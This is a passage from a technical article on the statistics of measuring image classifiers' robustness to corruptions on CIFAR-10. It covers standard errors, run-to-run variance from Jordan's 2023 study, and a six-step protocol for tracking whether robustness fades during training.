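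$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{10{,}000}\cdot\frac{1+74r}{75}}$$

| Correlation r | Standard error at 73% accuracy (points) | Equivalent number of independent images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 750,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 89,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 10,000 |

Researchers can calculate the standard error of the score without estimating r. They can find the share of each photograph's 75 versions that the network gets right, then divide the standard deviation of these 10,000 shares by 100.

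Comparisons between two checkpoints are more precise, because both classify the same images. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, the later checkpoint gets 300 right that the earlier one got wrong, and 200 wrong that the earlier one got right. The gain is one point, with a standard error of about √500/10,000, or 0.22 points. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard error of about 0.6 points at 73% accuracy.

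These figures describe how much a score would change with new photographs, not with a new training run. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports results from training a 9-layer ResNet 60,000 times, each for 64 epochs. Clean accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The first formula would predict 0.23, which is too high because most images are either easy or hard for every run.

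Nearly all of this spread came from luck on the particular test images. Jordan split the test set in half and found that the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that true accuracy varied by 0.03 points between runs. For four-epoch runs, however, the estimate was 0.52 points, so briefly trained networks do differ in true accuracy.

Real differences between runs are also larger when the test images differ from the training images. For ImageNet networks, Jordan estimated that the standard deviation between runs was 0.03 points on ordinary test images and 0.26 on sketches. This fits the large differences between runs that Patel and colleagues found under Gaussian noise. A single run is therefore especially unreliable for studying corruption robustness, even with a very large test set.

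All of these errors are small compared with the effect of changing the list of corruptions, which raised AugMix's error by almost 5 points.

### A sound study of training

To find out whether robustness fades, researchers could track standard training on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. **Train at least ten networks with different random seeds.** With the spread that Patel and colleagues found, a comparison of two methods with three runs each has a standard error of about 1 point for average corrupted accuracy and 3 points for Gaussian noise. With ten runs each, these fall to about 0.5 and 1.7.
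2. **Follow the whole learning-rate schedule.** Checkpoints should come from before and after every cut, and from several points within the first epoch. A second schedule with cuts at other epochs would show whether any peak moves with the learning rate.
3. **Record clean accuracy and all 75 corrupted accuracies at every checkpoint.** An average could hide a fall on noise behind a rise on fog. Saving the answer for each image would also allow comparisons image by image.
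4. **Fix the treatment of batch normalisation in advance.** The main results should use the stored averages, with a second test using averages recomputed from corrupted batches of a fixed size. A third test, with averages recomputed from clean training images, would show whether the stored values have lagged behind the weights.
5. **Keep selection separate from testing.** Researchers could hold out 5,000 training images, apply some of the CIFAR-10-C̄ corruptions to them, and use these to choose settings. CIFAR-10-C and the remaining new corruptions would then serve as the test.
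6. **Choose the peak in some runs and measure the fall in others.** The highest point of a noisy curve can't be below its end, so almost every run will seem to show some fading. If five runs suggest a peak at epoch 20, the other five can show how much accuracy changes between epoch 20 and the end.

Testing a network on all 75 sets after every epoch would take about five times as much computation as training it. Over 200 epochs, the network trains on 10 million images, but it would have to classify 150 million in the tests. Testing an image takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Testing at only 25 well-placed checkpoints would take less computation than the training.
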